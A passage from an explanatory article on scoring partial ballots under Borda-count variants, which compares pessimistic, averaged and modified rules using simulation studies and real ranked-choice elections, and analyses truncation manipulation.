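| Pessimistic | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Averaged | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Modified | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Pessimistic Borda works almost like letting each voter vote for three candidates, because every ranked candidate gets at least 7 points and moving from third place to first adds only 2. If one voter ranks X third and leaves Y unranked, outweighing that ballot takes four voters who rank Y first and X third under pessimistic Borda, three under averaged Borda, and one under the MBC.

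If every voter fills all three places, these treatments differ only in their point scale. Subtracting 3 from the averaged scores gives 6, 5, 4 and 0, a scale between the pessimistic 9, 8, 7 and 0 and the modified 3, 2, 1 and 0. The modified version gives the most weight to the order of the three names.

In an example from Bentert and Skowron, with six candidates and ballots capped at three names, the winner depends on the scoring variant. The five ballots are b, e, a (twice); b, d, a; c, e, a; and d, a, c. Candidate a is on every ballot but never first, while b is first on three ballots and missing from the other two. Pessimistic Borda elects a by 16 points to 15, averaged Borda elects b by 17 to 16, and the MBC elects b by 9 to 6. Pessimistic Borda scores b as if the two voters who left b off had ranked b last. If both had ranked b fourth on complete ballots, b would have won the full Borda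 count by 19 to 16.

Averaged Borda is a natural compromise when voters' lower preferences are unknown. It gives each unranked candidate the average score they would earn if those preferences were random, which is 3 points per ballot in the ten-candidate race. But real lower preferences are not random, and a candidate who is popular with other voters may often rank just below the cap.

### How often a capped count finds the Borda winner

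Researchers have tested caps on ballot length by generating complete rankings, cutting them short and checking whether the winner changes. In *The Likelihood of Choosing the Borda-Winner With Partial Preference Rankings*, Eğecioğlu and Giritligil (2011) generated 1,000 random elections for each combination of up to 30 candidates and 30 voters. Their model treats elections as the same if they differ only in the names of the voters or candidates, and makes each distinct election equally likely. They scored the capped ballots as the MBC does.

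With ten candidates and a cap of three, the capped count produced the same winner or set of tied winners as the full count in 47.1% of elections. This success rate passed 90% only when the cap reached eight. With the cap kept at three, the rate was 81.8% for five candidates and 25.9% for 20. For 30 voters, the rate is roughly (k + 1.4)/m, where k is the cap and m is the number of candidates, so it depends mainly on the share of candidates each voter ranks. A cap that works well for a small field can therefore fail badly if many more candidates enter.

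These figures describe electorates with no general agreement about the candidates. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, varied the level of agreement. Their model has one common ranking, and the probability of a voter's ranking is multiplied by φ for each pair of candidates it puts in the opposite order. When φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely, and lower values mean more agreement. They ran 1,000 elections with seven candidates for each setting and used averaged Borda for the capped count. The table shows how often averaged Borda found the full Borda winner.

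| φ | Cap of 1, 100 voters | Cap of 1, 500 voters | Cap of 2, 100 voters | Cap of 2, 500 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 96% | 85% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 77% | 77% | 87% |
| 1 | 43% | 40% | 58% | 58% |

The bottom row fits well with the earlier study. For seven candidates and a cap of two, Eğecioğlu and Giritligil found an exact match in 52.1% of elections, and 61.8% on a looser measure that gives partial credit when only some of the winners match. The other rows show that agreement among voters matters at least as much as the cap. Adding voters helps only if there is some agreement, because the genuine favourite then stands out more in both counts. When φ is 1, there is no genuine favourite and chance decides both counts.

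Ayadi and colleagues also tried 20 candidates and 2,000 voters. A cap of eight was enough to find the Borda winner with φ at 0.9, but with φ at 1, no cap below m−1 found the winner in every trial. They report that pessimistic scoring, which they confusingly call the modified Borda count, gave very similar results to averaged scoring.

Capped ballots work well under this model, since the candidate at the head of the common ranking tends to lead in first places, second places and so on down the ballot. Voters' preferences can also follow a pattern when there is no common ranking. Bentert and Skowron placed 50 candidates and up to 1,000 voters at random along a line, with each voter preferring the nearest candidates. A candidate near the middle does well in a full Borda count because few voters rank that candidate low. But if voters list only their nearest few candidates, those near the middle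 may appear on no more ballots than many others, and the capped scores of all these candidates may differ little.

In these elections, Bentert and Skowron got much better results by asking each voter to rank a few candidates chosen at random, and even two per voter can be enough. When a voter compares a candidate with a randomly chosen rival, the probability that the voter prefers the candidate is the candidate's Borda score on the voter's full ranking, divided by m−1. Averaging over many voters therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the full Borda count. A few hundred voters were usually enough for a good result, though capped ballots did better when preferences had little structure. Random lists would suit a survey or a panel of judges better than a public election, where many voters would find their favourite missing from their ballot.

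### The worst case

The simulations measure average performance, but a cap can do much worse in some elections. Bentert and Skowron measure this by the ratio of the elected candidate's full Borda score to that of the true Borda winner. With ten candidates and a cap of three, the guaranteed ratio under their formula is only 24/68, or about 35%. Ayadi and colleagues show that pessimistic scoring achieves this guarantee and that no other way of counting the capped ballots can improve on it. Under their bound for other treatments, the worst case is 33% or lower for averaged Borda and 27% or lower for the MBC.

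The elections behind these bounds are contrived. Two candidates tie on the capped ballots, and every voter who left them off would have put one of them fourth and the other last, so the capped count may elect the wrong one. In Bentert and Skowron's simulations, averaged and pessimistic scoring gave almost indistinguishable results, with averaged scoring slightly better. The guarantee is therefore a poor reason to choose pessimistic Borda, particularly because the rule gives so little weight to the order of the names on the ballot.

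### Evidence from real ballots

Ayadi and colleagues also drew samples from 3,662 ballots cast in the Dublin North constituency in 2002, where 12 candidates stood. With samples of 50 voters and a cap of three, the capped Borda count picked the sample's full Borda winner about 75% of the time. Eğecioğlu and Giritligil's formula gives only 37% for the same cap and number of candidates, which suggests that real voters agree more than random ones. The rate was higher in larger samples, but all the samples came from a single constituency.

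Much more election data exists for instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first preferences and transfers those votes. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023) found that capping ballots at three rankings left the instant-runoff winner unchanged in 96.8% of 1,073 elections with at least five candidates, most of them for Scottish councils. A cap of two left the winner unchanged in 89.7% of the elections they could test.

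These figures should not be applied to Borda, because instant runoff uses a lower preference only after every candidate ranked above it has been eliminated, whereas a Borda count uses every preference from the start. Dickerson and colleagues also point out that voters may respond to a cap by leaving off a favourite who has no chance and ranking stronger candidates instead. None of these tests can measure that effect, because they all shorten ballots that real or simulated voters had filled in without the cap.

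### Combining a steep scale with a cap

A cap on ballot length does less harm on a top-heavy scale because the places it cuts off carry a smaller share of the points. With ten candidates and last place worth 0, the top three places carry 53% of a ballot's points under Borda, 66% on the quadratic scale, 79% under Dowdall and 88% on the exponential scale.

The simulations show the same pattern. Ayadi and colleagues, who call Dowdall the Harmonic rule, found that with seven candidates, 500 voters and no common ranking, a cap of two preserved the Dowdall winner 86% of the time, against 58% for Borda. In the Dublin samples of 50 voters, a cap of three preserved the Dowdall winner 92% of the time, against about 75% for Borda. They attribute this to Dowdall's closeness to plurality, which uses only first choices and so would lose nothing even under a cap of one. A high success rate shows only that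 the capped count usually elects the same candidate as the full Dowdall count, which can elect a candidate whom most voters put last.

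## Counting the same ballots under each rule

In 2022, three candidates ran for the District 6 seat in the Alaska House of Representatives: Sarah Vance, a Republican, and two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant. Vance won the instant-runoff count outright with 52% of first choices. Fox and Bruyns published the rankings and found that their five Borda rules did not all produce the same winner.

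| First choice | No second choice | Vance second | Flora second | Bryant second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | 3,907 | – | 735 | 318 | 4,960 |
| Flora | 1,708 | 382 | – | 2,118 | 4,208 |
| Bryant | 125 | 41 | 185 | – | 351 |

Pessimistic Borda is the easiest to work out by hand. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, Vance gets 9,920 points from 4,960 first places and 423 from second places, for a total of 10,343. Flora gets 8,416 from first places and 920 from second places, for a total of 9,336. The other rules give different points to the candidates whom bullet voters left out.

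| Rule | Vance | Flora | Bryant | Winner and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (2, 1, 0) | 10,343 | 9,336 | 3,138 | Vance by 1,007 |
| Averaged (2, 1, 0) | 11,259.5 | 11,352 | 5,945.5 | Flora by 92.5 |
| MBC | 6,436 | 7,628 | 3,013 | Flora by 1,192 |
| Exponential, averaged (4, 2, 1) | 25,738.5 | 25,079 | 15,815.5 | Vance by 659.5 |

The MBC totals are based on scores of 2, 1, 0 for a ballot with three names rather than 3, 2, 1, which leaves the margins unchanged. Vance also wins under BCU and on the quadratic scale, which is the same as the exponential scale here.

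### Why the winner changes

Vance and Flora draw their support from different kinds of ballot. On the 3,779 ballots that rank at least two candidates, Flora leads Vance by 5,920 points to 2,529, a margin of 3,391. But Vance leads on bullet votes, with 3,907 to Flora's 1,708.

Suppose each unranked candidate on a bullet vote gets u points. A bullet vote for Vance then puts Vance 2 − u points ahead of Flora, and one for Flora puts Flora ahead by the same amount. A bullet vote for Bryant gives both of them u points. Vance has 2,199 more bullet votes than Flora, but Flora leads by 3,391 points on the other ballots, so Vance's overall lead is 2,199 × (2 − u) − 3,391, or 1,007 − 2,199u.

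The lead disappears when u is about 0.46. Pessimistic Borda sets u at 0, averaged Borda at 0.5 and the MBC, in its optimistic form, at 1. The 3,907 people who ranked only Vance therefore decide the election. They were 79% of Vance's supporters, while 41% of Flora's supporters cast bullet votes.

In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) fill in the missing second choices on bullet votes by copying those of other voters with the same favourite. Among Vance's supporters who gave a second choice, 70% chose Flora. Completing all the District 6 bullet votes this way gives Flora 12,165 points and Vance 10,627, a wider margin than under the MBC. But only about a fifth of Vance's supporters ranked anyone else, and the rest may have liked Flora much less.

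The point scale can also change the result. On a 1, λ, 0 scale with averaging, each unranked candidate on a bullet vote gets λ/2. Vance has 752 more first places than Flora but 497 fewer second places, and is left off 2,199 fewer bullet votes. Vance's lead is therefore 752 − 497λ − 1,099.5λ, which is positive when λ is below about 0.47. Borda's 1/2 is just above that value, while the exponential scale's 1/3 and Dowdall's 1/4 are well below it. Whether Flora should have been elected when a majority put Vance first is a separate question about Condorcet and majority failures.

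### A shortcut for comparing three of the rules

In District 6, Vance leads by 1,007 points under pessimistic Borda, trails by 1,192 under the MBC, and trails by 92.5 under averaged Borda, exactly halfway between the other two margins. The averaged margin is the midpoint for any number of candidates, because averaged Borda's gap between the last ranked candidate and the unranked ones, (m−k+1)/2, is the mean of the gaps under pessimistic Borda (m−k) and the MBC (1).

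An election authority can check how much its choice of rule matters by comparing the winners under pessimistic Borda and the MBC. If both rules elect the same candidate, averaged Borda must elect that candidate too, because the candidate's lead over each rival under averaged Borda is the mean of the leads under the other two rules. If they elect different candidates, the treatment of blanks has decided the election. This check does not cover BCU or a change of point scale.

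### Oakland's school board race

The 2022 District 4 school board race in Oakland, California, was even closer. Its three listed candidates were Mike Hutchinson, Nick Resnick and Pecolia Manigo.

| First choice | No second choice | Hutchinson second | Resnick second | Manigo second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | 2,327 | – | 2,337 | 3,563 | 8,227 |
| Resnick | 3,740 | 3,095 | – | 3,180 | 10,015 |
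| Manigo | 1,846 | 4,194 | 2,150 | – | 8,190 |

Resnick had the most first choices and the most bullet votes, while Hutchinson had far more second choices. Pessimistic Borda elects Resnick by 24,517 points to Hutchinson's 23,743, a lead of 774. Resnick had 1,413 more bullet votes than Hutchinson, so under the other variants the lead is 774 − 1,413u, where u is the number of points the rule takes off a bullet vote's advantage to its candidate. The lead disappears when u is about 0.55. Averaged Borda, with u = 0.5, elects Resnick by 67.5 points, and the MBC, with u = 1, elects Hutchinson by 639. Of the five rules Fox and Bruyns tested, only the MBC elects Hutchinson, who also won the correct instant-runoff count.

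Averaged Borda therefore picks the same winner as the MBC in Alaska and the same winner as pessimistic Borda in Oakland. Its margin is under 100 points in both elections, so a small change in turnout could have reversed either result.

### Deciding who counts as a candidate

The Oakland result also depends on whether write-in candidates are counted. Voters could write in two names, so a ballot had room for five candidates. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, counted the ballots with and without the write-ins. Write-ins received only 269 first choices, but including them changes the winner under pessimistic Borda from Resnick to Hutchinson, who leads by 61,969 points to 61,480.

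The longer point scale alone causes this change, even if nobody writes in a name. A second place is worth half as much as a first with three candidates and three-quarters as much with five. Applying the five-candidate scale to the rankings of the three listed candidates gives Hutchinson 62,109 points and Resnick 61,555. The winner under averaged Borda also changes to Hutchinson, by 72,151 to 71,554.5.

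The MBC avoids this problem because a candidate whom nobody ranks has no effect on its scores. Under the MBC, Hutchinson leads Manigo, the runner-up, by 139 points in both of McCune's counts. An authority using the pessimistic or averaged rule must decide before the election whether write-in lines count as candidates.

Dropping minor candidates can have a similar effect. Five people stood for the Ward 2 seat on Minneapolis City Council in 2021, and voters could rank three. Fox and Bruyns scored all five and found that Yusra Arab wins under every one of their rules. McCune and Wilson first removed the two weakest candidates and moved the others up. Arab then comes first under pessimistic Borda but last under optimistic Borda. Cam Gordon comes last under averaged Borda, and Robin Worlobah comes last under pessimistic Borda.

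### The study of 421 elections

The Alaska and Oakland races come from Fox and Bruyns's main dataset, which contains 421 American ranked-choice elections held between 2004 and 2023. Most were for local offices, but some were congressional elections or presidential primaries. About three-quarters of the elections were in Minneapolis, New York, San Francisco, Alaska and Oakland. One candidate had a majority of first choices in 228 elections, and 419 had a Condorcet winner.

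The comparison covered BCU, the MBC, averaged Borda, and the exponential and quadratic scales with averaging. It did not include Dowdall or pessimistic Borda with last place worth 0.

Before counting, they cleaned the ballots in four ways:

- If a voter ranked the same candidate more than once, they kept only the highest ranking.
- If a voter skipped a rank, they moved the lower choices up.
- If a voter gave two candidates the same rank, they discarded that rank and everything below it.
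- They removed all write-ins, which never received more than 1.6% of first choices.

These conventions are reasonable, but not all election offices follow them. According to McCune, Alaska ignores everything after two consecutive skipped ranks, and Minneapolis skips a shared rank and continues down the ballot. In Oakland, 225 ballots had a shared rank and 304 had a candidate ranked after a skipped rank. Both numbers exceed Resnick's 67.5-point lead under averaged Borda, so a different convention could conceivably change that result.

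Mistakes in applying the conventions can also change the declared winner. Oakland's counting software failed to move up the next choice on 235 ballots whose first rank was blank or held a write-in, so officials declared Resnick the winner. Hutchinson took the seat only after officials found the error.

To find manipulation failures, Fox and Bruyns took each losing candidate in turn. For truncation, they found every ballot that ranked this candidate above the winner, then deleted the winner and everyone ranked below. For compromise, they moved the losing candidate to the top of those ballots. They recorded a failure if the candidate then won. If truncation made a third candidate win, they looked for a smaller group of voters or a different place to cut the ballots that would work.

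### What instant-runoff ballots cannot show

The main limitation is that voters filled in these ballots for an instant-runoff count. Ranking a lower choice cannot hurt a higher one under instant runoff, but it can under BCU or averaged Borda, so voters might rank fewer candidates under those two rules. The MBC would give them a reason to rank more. Fox and Bruyns acknowledge that preferences might differ, but argue that looking for opportunities to manipulate the count removes the concern. This removes only part of the concern, because their tests start from the ballots as cast, and a different rule could change the starting margins and the number of bullet votes.

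Some elections also cap how many candidates a voter can rank. Dickerson and colleagues note that New York limits voters to five names. New York and Minneapolis together account for 137 of the 421 elections. Where more candidates stood than voters could rank, the data don't show whether a voter stopped because they had no further preferences or because they ran out of space.

### How often the rules agree

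All five rules elect the same candidate in 384 of the 421 elections, or about 91%. The three rules that use averaging agree in nearly 96%. Those three differ only in their point scales, so the scale alone changes the winner in about 4% of elections. In roughly another 5%, the three agree but BCU or the MBC elects someone else.

In the 2008 race for Pierce County executive in Washington, the winner depends on the scale. Pat McCarthy wins under BCU, the MBC and averaged Borda, but Shawn Bunney, who had the most first choices, wins on the exponential and quadratic scales. Under averaged Borda, the second and third of the four candidates finish within 3% of McCarthy's total.

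The overall agreement rate is high partly because many of the elections had a candidate with a majority of first choices. Fox and Bruyns's counts of majority failures imply that the five rules disagree in only six of these 228 elections. The other 31 disagreements are among the 193 elections without a majority favourite, so the choice of rule changes the winner in about one in six of those.

Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, recounted 452 single-seat political elections, many of them American, under plurality, instant runoff, Borda, Condorcet and Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. All the methods elected the same candidate in 88.1% of these elections, slightly below the 91% reported above. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ,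 but choosing between versions of Borda seems to matter almost as much as choosing between Borda and quite different voting methods.

*Does the Choice of Preferential Voting Method Matter?* (McCune and McCune, 2024) compares seven methods, including two versions of Borda, on more than 200 American elections. It concludes that the method matters less often than much of the theoretical literature suggests. But Fox and Bruyns report that plurality and one of the Borda versions agreed in only about 76% of those elections, the lowest rate for any pair.

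In 2024–25, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy carried out a larger project, an *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, covering about 4,000 elections and several versions of Borda. The institute found that instant runoff and Condorcet methods performed best overall, judged by their resistance to spoilers and strategic voting and by how rarely they elected weak candidates.

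### One point decides a five-candidate election

Calia and colleagues gave last place 1 point in their Borda counts, as BCU does, and one of their examples shows that this choice can matter even with several candidates. James Bray won the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, which had five candidates and 13,318 voters. He had the most first choices and was the Condorcet winner, but in the Borda recount an unnamed rival beat him by 39,518 points to 39,424.

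The published figures also include the number of ballots that ranked each candidate, 10,710 for Bray and 10,914 for the rival. Subtracting 1 point for each of these ballots from the candidates' totals gives the pessimistic result, which Bray wins by 28,714 to 28,604. Fox and Bruyns's results for BCU are therefore only an approximate guide to pessimistic Borda, and the two rules are most likely to pick different winners in close elections like this one.

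### When to expect different winners

How blanks are scored doesn't affect the winner if every ballot is complete, since there are no blanks, or if every ballot is a bullet vote, since the candidate with the most votes then wins under all of these rules. Real elections fall in between. Calia and colleagues found that 41.8% of voters across 430 elections ranked only one candidate, with a standard deviation of 21.3 percentage points between elections. In American elections with three candidates, McCune and Wilson put the median share at about 35%, leaving out races in which one candidate took more than 70% of first choices.

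With three candidates, moving from pessimistic Borda to the MBC reduces the leader's margin over a rival by however many more bullet votes the leader has than the rival. The rival can overtake only if that difference is larger than the original margin, so a high rate of bullet voting is not enough on its own to make the rules pick different winners.

| Election | Leader under pessimistic Borda | Lead over main rival | Leader's extra bullet votes | Lead under averaged Borda | Lead under the MBC |
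|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska District 6, 2022 | Vance | 1,007 | 2,199 | −92.5 | −1,192 |
| Oakland District 4, 2022 | Resnick | 774 | 1,413 | 67.5 | −639 |
| Queens borough president primary, 2021 | Crowley | 2,568 | 1,557 | 1,789.5 | 1,011 |

In the Queens primary, only 192 first choices out of 195,096 ballots separated Elizabeth Crowley and Donovan Richards. More than 80,000 voters cast bullet votes, but the two leading candidates received similar numbers of them, so Crowley wins under all three treatments of blanks. In the August 2022 Alaska special election for the US House, Mary Peltola had more bullet votes than Nick Begich, so Begich's lead over her grows from about 18,600 points under pessimistic Borda to about 31,000 under the MBC.

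With more than three candidates, longer partial ballots can also affect the margin. Switching from pessimistic Borda to the MBC reduces the leader's margin by m−k−1 points for each ballot that ranks the leader but not the rival, and increases it by the same amount for each ballot that ranks the rival but not the leader. A bullet vote for either candidate shifts the margin by 8 points in a ten-candidate race, compared with 1 point in a three-candidate race.

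The results are therefore most likely to differ when one leading candidate's supporters stop early and the other's continue down the ballot. District 6 fits this pattern. One Republican ran against two independents, and supporters of each independent often ranked the other second. More than 90% of the voters who put an independent first ranked Vance last or not at all.

McCune and Wilson reduced 1,128 Scottish council elections to three candidates each and checked how often the instant-runoff winner had the lowest Borda score. This happened in 57 contests under optimistic Borda, 10 under pessimistic Borda and 4 under averaged Borda, so the optimistic and pessimistic rules put different candidates last in at least 47 contests. Most of these elections filled several seats, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the rules would elect different winners in a single-seat race.

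## Checking for truncation failures

The published result of a count doesn't show whether some voters could have changed it by ranking fewer candidates. Finding out requires shortening the right ballots and recounting. The political scientist Steven Brams drew attention to the problem in a 1982 note on the American Mathematical Society's nominating system. By his later account, the example in the note used the single transferable vote, the multi-seat form of instant runoff, with four candidates for two seats. Fishburn and Brams (1984), in *Manipulability of voting by sincere truncation of preferences*, called the tactic "sincere truncation" and classed it as a weak form of strategic voting.

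Kamwa (2021), in *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect …*, notes that early work on truncation assumed that unranked candidates get no points. That assumption matters more than any other feature of the rule.

### Running the test

Fox and Bruyns searched for truncation failures by computer, but the same steps work on a spreadsheet.

1. Count the ballots as cast and call the winner W. Choose one of the losing candidates, L.
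2. Find every ballot that ranks L above W.
3. On each of these ballots, delete W and everyone below W.
4. Recount under the same rule. If L wins, the election has a truncation failure.
5. If a third candidate wins, try shortening fewer ballots or cutting them at a different place.
6. Repeat for every other losing candidate.

Step 5 is necessary only if L has overtaken W in the recount. Under every Borda variant compared here, a cut exactly at W helps L against W at least as much as any other cut. So if L is still behind W after the recount, truncation cannot elect L, no matter who came first.

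The search in step 5 is unnecessary under pessimistic Borda and BCU. Cutting each ballot immediately below L leaves L's points unchanged and gives every candidate ranked below L 0 points, so no other cut can help L more. One recount per losing candidate is therefore enough. This simplicity also helps manipulators. *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* (2015) reports that allowing short ballots makes manipulation computationally easier in the worst case for every scoring rule that gives unranked candidates the lowest score.

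Kamwa and Moyouwou (2019) prove in *Susceptibility to Manipulation by Sincere Truncation* that, with three candidates, pessimistic scoring allows a truncation failure in L's favour exactly when L would win if all of L's first-choice supporters cast bullet votes. The other voters who prefer L to W can't help by truncating, because they rank L second and W third. They already give W nothing, and a bullet vote would only take points from L. The tactic therefore needs no deal between supporters of different candidates, since L's campaign can ask its own voters to rank nobody else.

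Kamwa states the same three-candidate test for averaged Borda, where it can miss a failure. Suppose six voters rank A, C, B, three rank B, A, C and four rank B, C, A. A wins with 15 points to 14 for B and 10 for C. If the three B, A, C voters cast bullet votes, A falls to 13.5 and B wins. If the four B, C, A voters also cast bullet votes, each gives A half a point instead of 0, and A wins again with 15.5. The three-candidate test has all of B's supporters cast bullet votes, so it misses this failure. The six-step test finds it because it cuts a B, C, A ballot just before A, which leaves the scores unchanged under averaged Borda.

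### How much the winner loses

The variants differ in how many points W loses when a voter truncates a ballot. With m candidates and last place worth 0, W gets m−r points from a voter who ranks W in place r. If that voter instead leaves W and everyone below W unranked, W loses all of those points under pessimistic Borda. W loses half of them under averaged Borda, which gives each unranked candidate the average of the scores from m−r down to 0. W loses none under optimistic Borda, which gives each unranked candidate the highest of those scores.

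The same effect appears in the gap between a voter's first and second choices, which is 1 point on a complete ballot. A bullet vote widens this gap to m−1 points under pessimistic Borda and m/2 under averaged Borda, but leaves it at 1 under the MBC.

Under averaged Borda, a complete ballot in a ten-candidate race puts the favourite 9 points ahead of the candidate in last place, and a bullet vote reduces that lead to 5. The bullet vote helps the favourite against the candidates the voter would have ranked second to fifth, makes no difference against the sixth, and hurts against the other four. To benefit from truncating, the voter must therefore know which rival is the real threat. Under pessimistic Borda, the voter doesn't need to know this, because a bullet vote never weakens the favourite against anybody. But if the favourite has no chance, the bullet voter has given up any say among the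 candidates who do.

The three-voter election from the beginning shows all of this. Two voters rank A, B, C, D and one ranks B, C, D, A. The table gives the result when neither, one or both of A's supporters cast bullet votes, using the optimistic form of the MBC.

| Rule | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | B wins 7–6 | A wins 6–5 | A wins 6–3 |
| Untreated (BCU) | B wins 10–9 | A wins 9–7 | A wins 9–4 |
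| Averaged | B wins 7–6 | A and B tie at 6 | A wins 6–5 |
| MBC | B wins 7–6 | B wins 7–6 | B wins 7–6 |

The manipulation still works under averaged Borda, but it takes two voters instead of one. It isn't possible on the exponential scale, where A wins the sincere count by 17 points to 16 and B's only supporter can't lower A's score by truncating because that voter already ranks A last.

### Why the MBC is immune

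The MBC's resistance in that table holds beyond the example. If a voter who prefers L to W keeps the top j candidates on the ballot and drops the rest, the optimistic form of the rule leaves the kept candidates' scores unchanged and gives each dropped candidate m−j−1. The highest dropped candidate already had that score, so only the others gain, and the lowest gains the most.

If the voter keeps both L and W, neither score changes. If the voter keeps L and drops W, L's score stays the same and W's stays the same or rises. If the voter drops both, they get equal scores on a ballot that used to put L ahead. L never gains on W in any case, so a group of voters who all prefer L to W cannot reduce W's lead by truncating, whatever the group's size and wherever its members stop ranking. Since the two forms of the rule always give the same margins, the proof also covers the MBC.

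The argument does not require equal steps between places. Kamwa uses a similar proof to show that every scoring rule decided in a single count is immune if it treats unranked candidates optimistically. The exponential, quadratic and Dowdall scales could all be protected this way. The result does not cover rules that eliminate candidates in rounds.

Kruger and Terzopoulou (2020), in *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences*, give a more general condition. They let voters report any set of pairwise comparisons that contains no cycle, and ask when a voter could gain by omitting true comparisons. A scoring rule is immune to this exactly when an omission never widens the point gap between a candidate the voter prefers and one the voter likes less. An authority with an unusual point scale can therefore check pairs of ballots instead of whole elections, by comparing a complete ballot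 with its shortened versions and looking for a gap that grows.

The 2022 version of Kamwa's paper, *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox*, adds a fourth treatment called round-down. Like the MBC, round-down gives the last ranked candidate the second-lowest score on the scale and counts upward from there. The paper describes every treatment except the optimistic one as vulnerable, but also describes the MBC as immune. These statements are consistent because round-down is immune on some scales and vulnerable on others.

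On a 1, λ, 0 scale, where λ is the value of second place, a complete ballot puts the first choice 1−λ ahead of the second. A round-down bullet vote gives the first choice λ and the others nothing, a gap of λ. Truncation therefore widens the gap only if λ is more than 1/2. Borda, where λ is exactly 1/2, and top-heavy scales, where it is lower, are safe. Scales on which second place is worth nearly as much as first are unsafe. One example is 1, 1, 0, where a voter in effect votes against one candidate.

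### How often a failure is possible in theory

Kamwa calculated how often three-candidate elections have a truncation failure, using a model in which all voters have complete rankings, the electorate is very large, and every way of distributing the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. The pessimistic figures come from Kamwa's earlier work with Moyouwou. The table gives Kamwa's results for several scales, but those for the exponential scale and Dowdall are interpolated between published values.

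| Scale (value of second place) | Pessimistic | Averaged | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote against one candidate (1) | 75.0% | 34.0% | 0 |
| Borda (1/2) | 37.1% | 17.8% | 0 |
| Exponential or quadratic (1/3) | about 23% | about 11% | 0 |
| Dowdall (1/4) | about 17% | about 8% | 0 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0 |

Averaging roughly halves the probability at every point on the scale, as expected, since each cut ballot takes half as much from the winner. The misstated test for averaged scoring doesn't seem to have affected the figures, because as λ approaches 0, the averaged probability in Kamwa's formulas becomes exactly half the pessimistic one, as the correct test implies, rather than the quarter that the misstated test would give.

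A steeper scale has a similar effect. With three candidates, a voter can only withhold second-place points from the winner, and a steeper scale makes those worth less relative to first place. Moving from Borda to Dowdall under pessimistic scoring cuts the probability from 37% to about 17%, slightly below the figure for averaged Borda. An authority that wants to keep the simple rule of giving unranked candidates nothing can therefore get about as much protection by changing the scale as by averaging, but it also takes on the other weaknesses of top-heavy scales.

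No scale except plurality rules out truncation failures altogether. Kamwa and Moyouwou construct an election with 45 voters in which each of three candidates has 15 first places, so second places decide the result. Candidate a has 17 second places, b has 16 and c has 12. If two voters who rank b, a, c cast bullet votes for b, a drops to 15 second places and b wins under pessimistic scoring, however little a second place is worth. Under averaged scoring, it would take three such voters.

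The model gives little information about how likely a failure is in any particular country, because it contains no parties or front-runners and makes close three-way contests as likely as any other distribution of opinion. It is useful for comparing rules under identical conditions.

### Larger fields and steeper scales

With more candidates, the benefit of a steep scale depends on where voters rank the winner. For six candidates with averaging, the next table shows how many points W loses when a voter leaves W and everyone below W unranked, as a share of the point difference between first and last place.

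| W's place on the ballot | Borda | Quadratic | Exponential | Dowdall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 40% | 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 3rd | 30% | 23% | 14% | 12% |
| 4th | 20% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 10% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The quadratic scale gives no protection against voters who rank the winner second, and these voters can take the most points from the winner by truncating. It improves on Borda only for ballots that place the winner lower. The exponential scale protects somewhat better when the winner is ranked second and much better when the winner is ranked lower.

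### Truncation failures in real elections

Fox and Bruyns applied their test to the 421 American elections described earlier, taking the instant-runoff ballots as voters had cast them.

| Rule | Share with a truncation failure | Approximate number of elections |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated (BCU) | 46.6% | 196 |
| Averaged | 22.3% | 94 |
| Quadratic, averaged | 17.8% | 75 |
| Exponential, averaged | 12.1% | 51 |
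| MBC | 0 | 0 |

The order matches the theory, and BCU's rate is about twice that of averaged Borda, close to Kamwa's ratio for pessimistic scoring. The resemblance is partly coincidental, because BCU, unlike pessimistic Borda, gives more points for a last place than for a blank, which causes failures that would not occur on a sound scale. In the two-candidate San Leandro race of 2018, Thomas beats Aguilar by 60 points under BCU. If 61 of the 7,570 Aguilar supporters who ranked Thomas second had left that line blank, Aguilar would have won. If last place were worth 0, truncation could never change the result of a two-candidate election. The rate for pessimistic Borda is probably lower than 46.6%, but nobody has published it for these elections.

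The figures also count every failure equally, whether it needs sixty voters or twenty thousand. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, but Bob Kiss won the instant-runoff count. BCU elects Montroll by 26,194 points to Kiss's 23,427. Second place is worth 4 points under BCU with five candidates, so each voter who ranked Kiss first and Montroll second could take 4 points from Montroll by voting for Kiss alone. There were 1,328 such voters, and 692 of them, just over half, would have been enough to elect Kiss. The exponential scale also has a truncation failure in this election, but averaged Borda and the quadratic scale do not.

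In Alaska's District 6, averaged Borda elects Louis Flora over Sarah Vance by 92.5 points. A ballot ranking Vance, Flora, Bryant gives Flora 1 point, while a bullet vote for Vance gives him half a point. If 186 of the 735 voters with that ranking had stopped after Vance, she would have won. Vance was the Condorcet winner and had a majority of first places, whereas in Burlington truncation would have defeated the Condorcet winner. A truncation failure therefore shows that the result depends on how much voters chose to reveal, but the sincere result isn't necessarily better.

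District 6 also shows a limit of the test. Almost four-fifths of Vance's supporters ranked nobody else, and the test cannot shorten a ballot with only one name. If many of those voters had a second choice but left it off, much of the truncation had already happened, and the test treats those ballots as sincere. The published rates therefore measure only how much further voters could have truncated their ballots.

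### When a steep scale makes things worse

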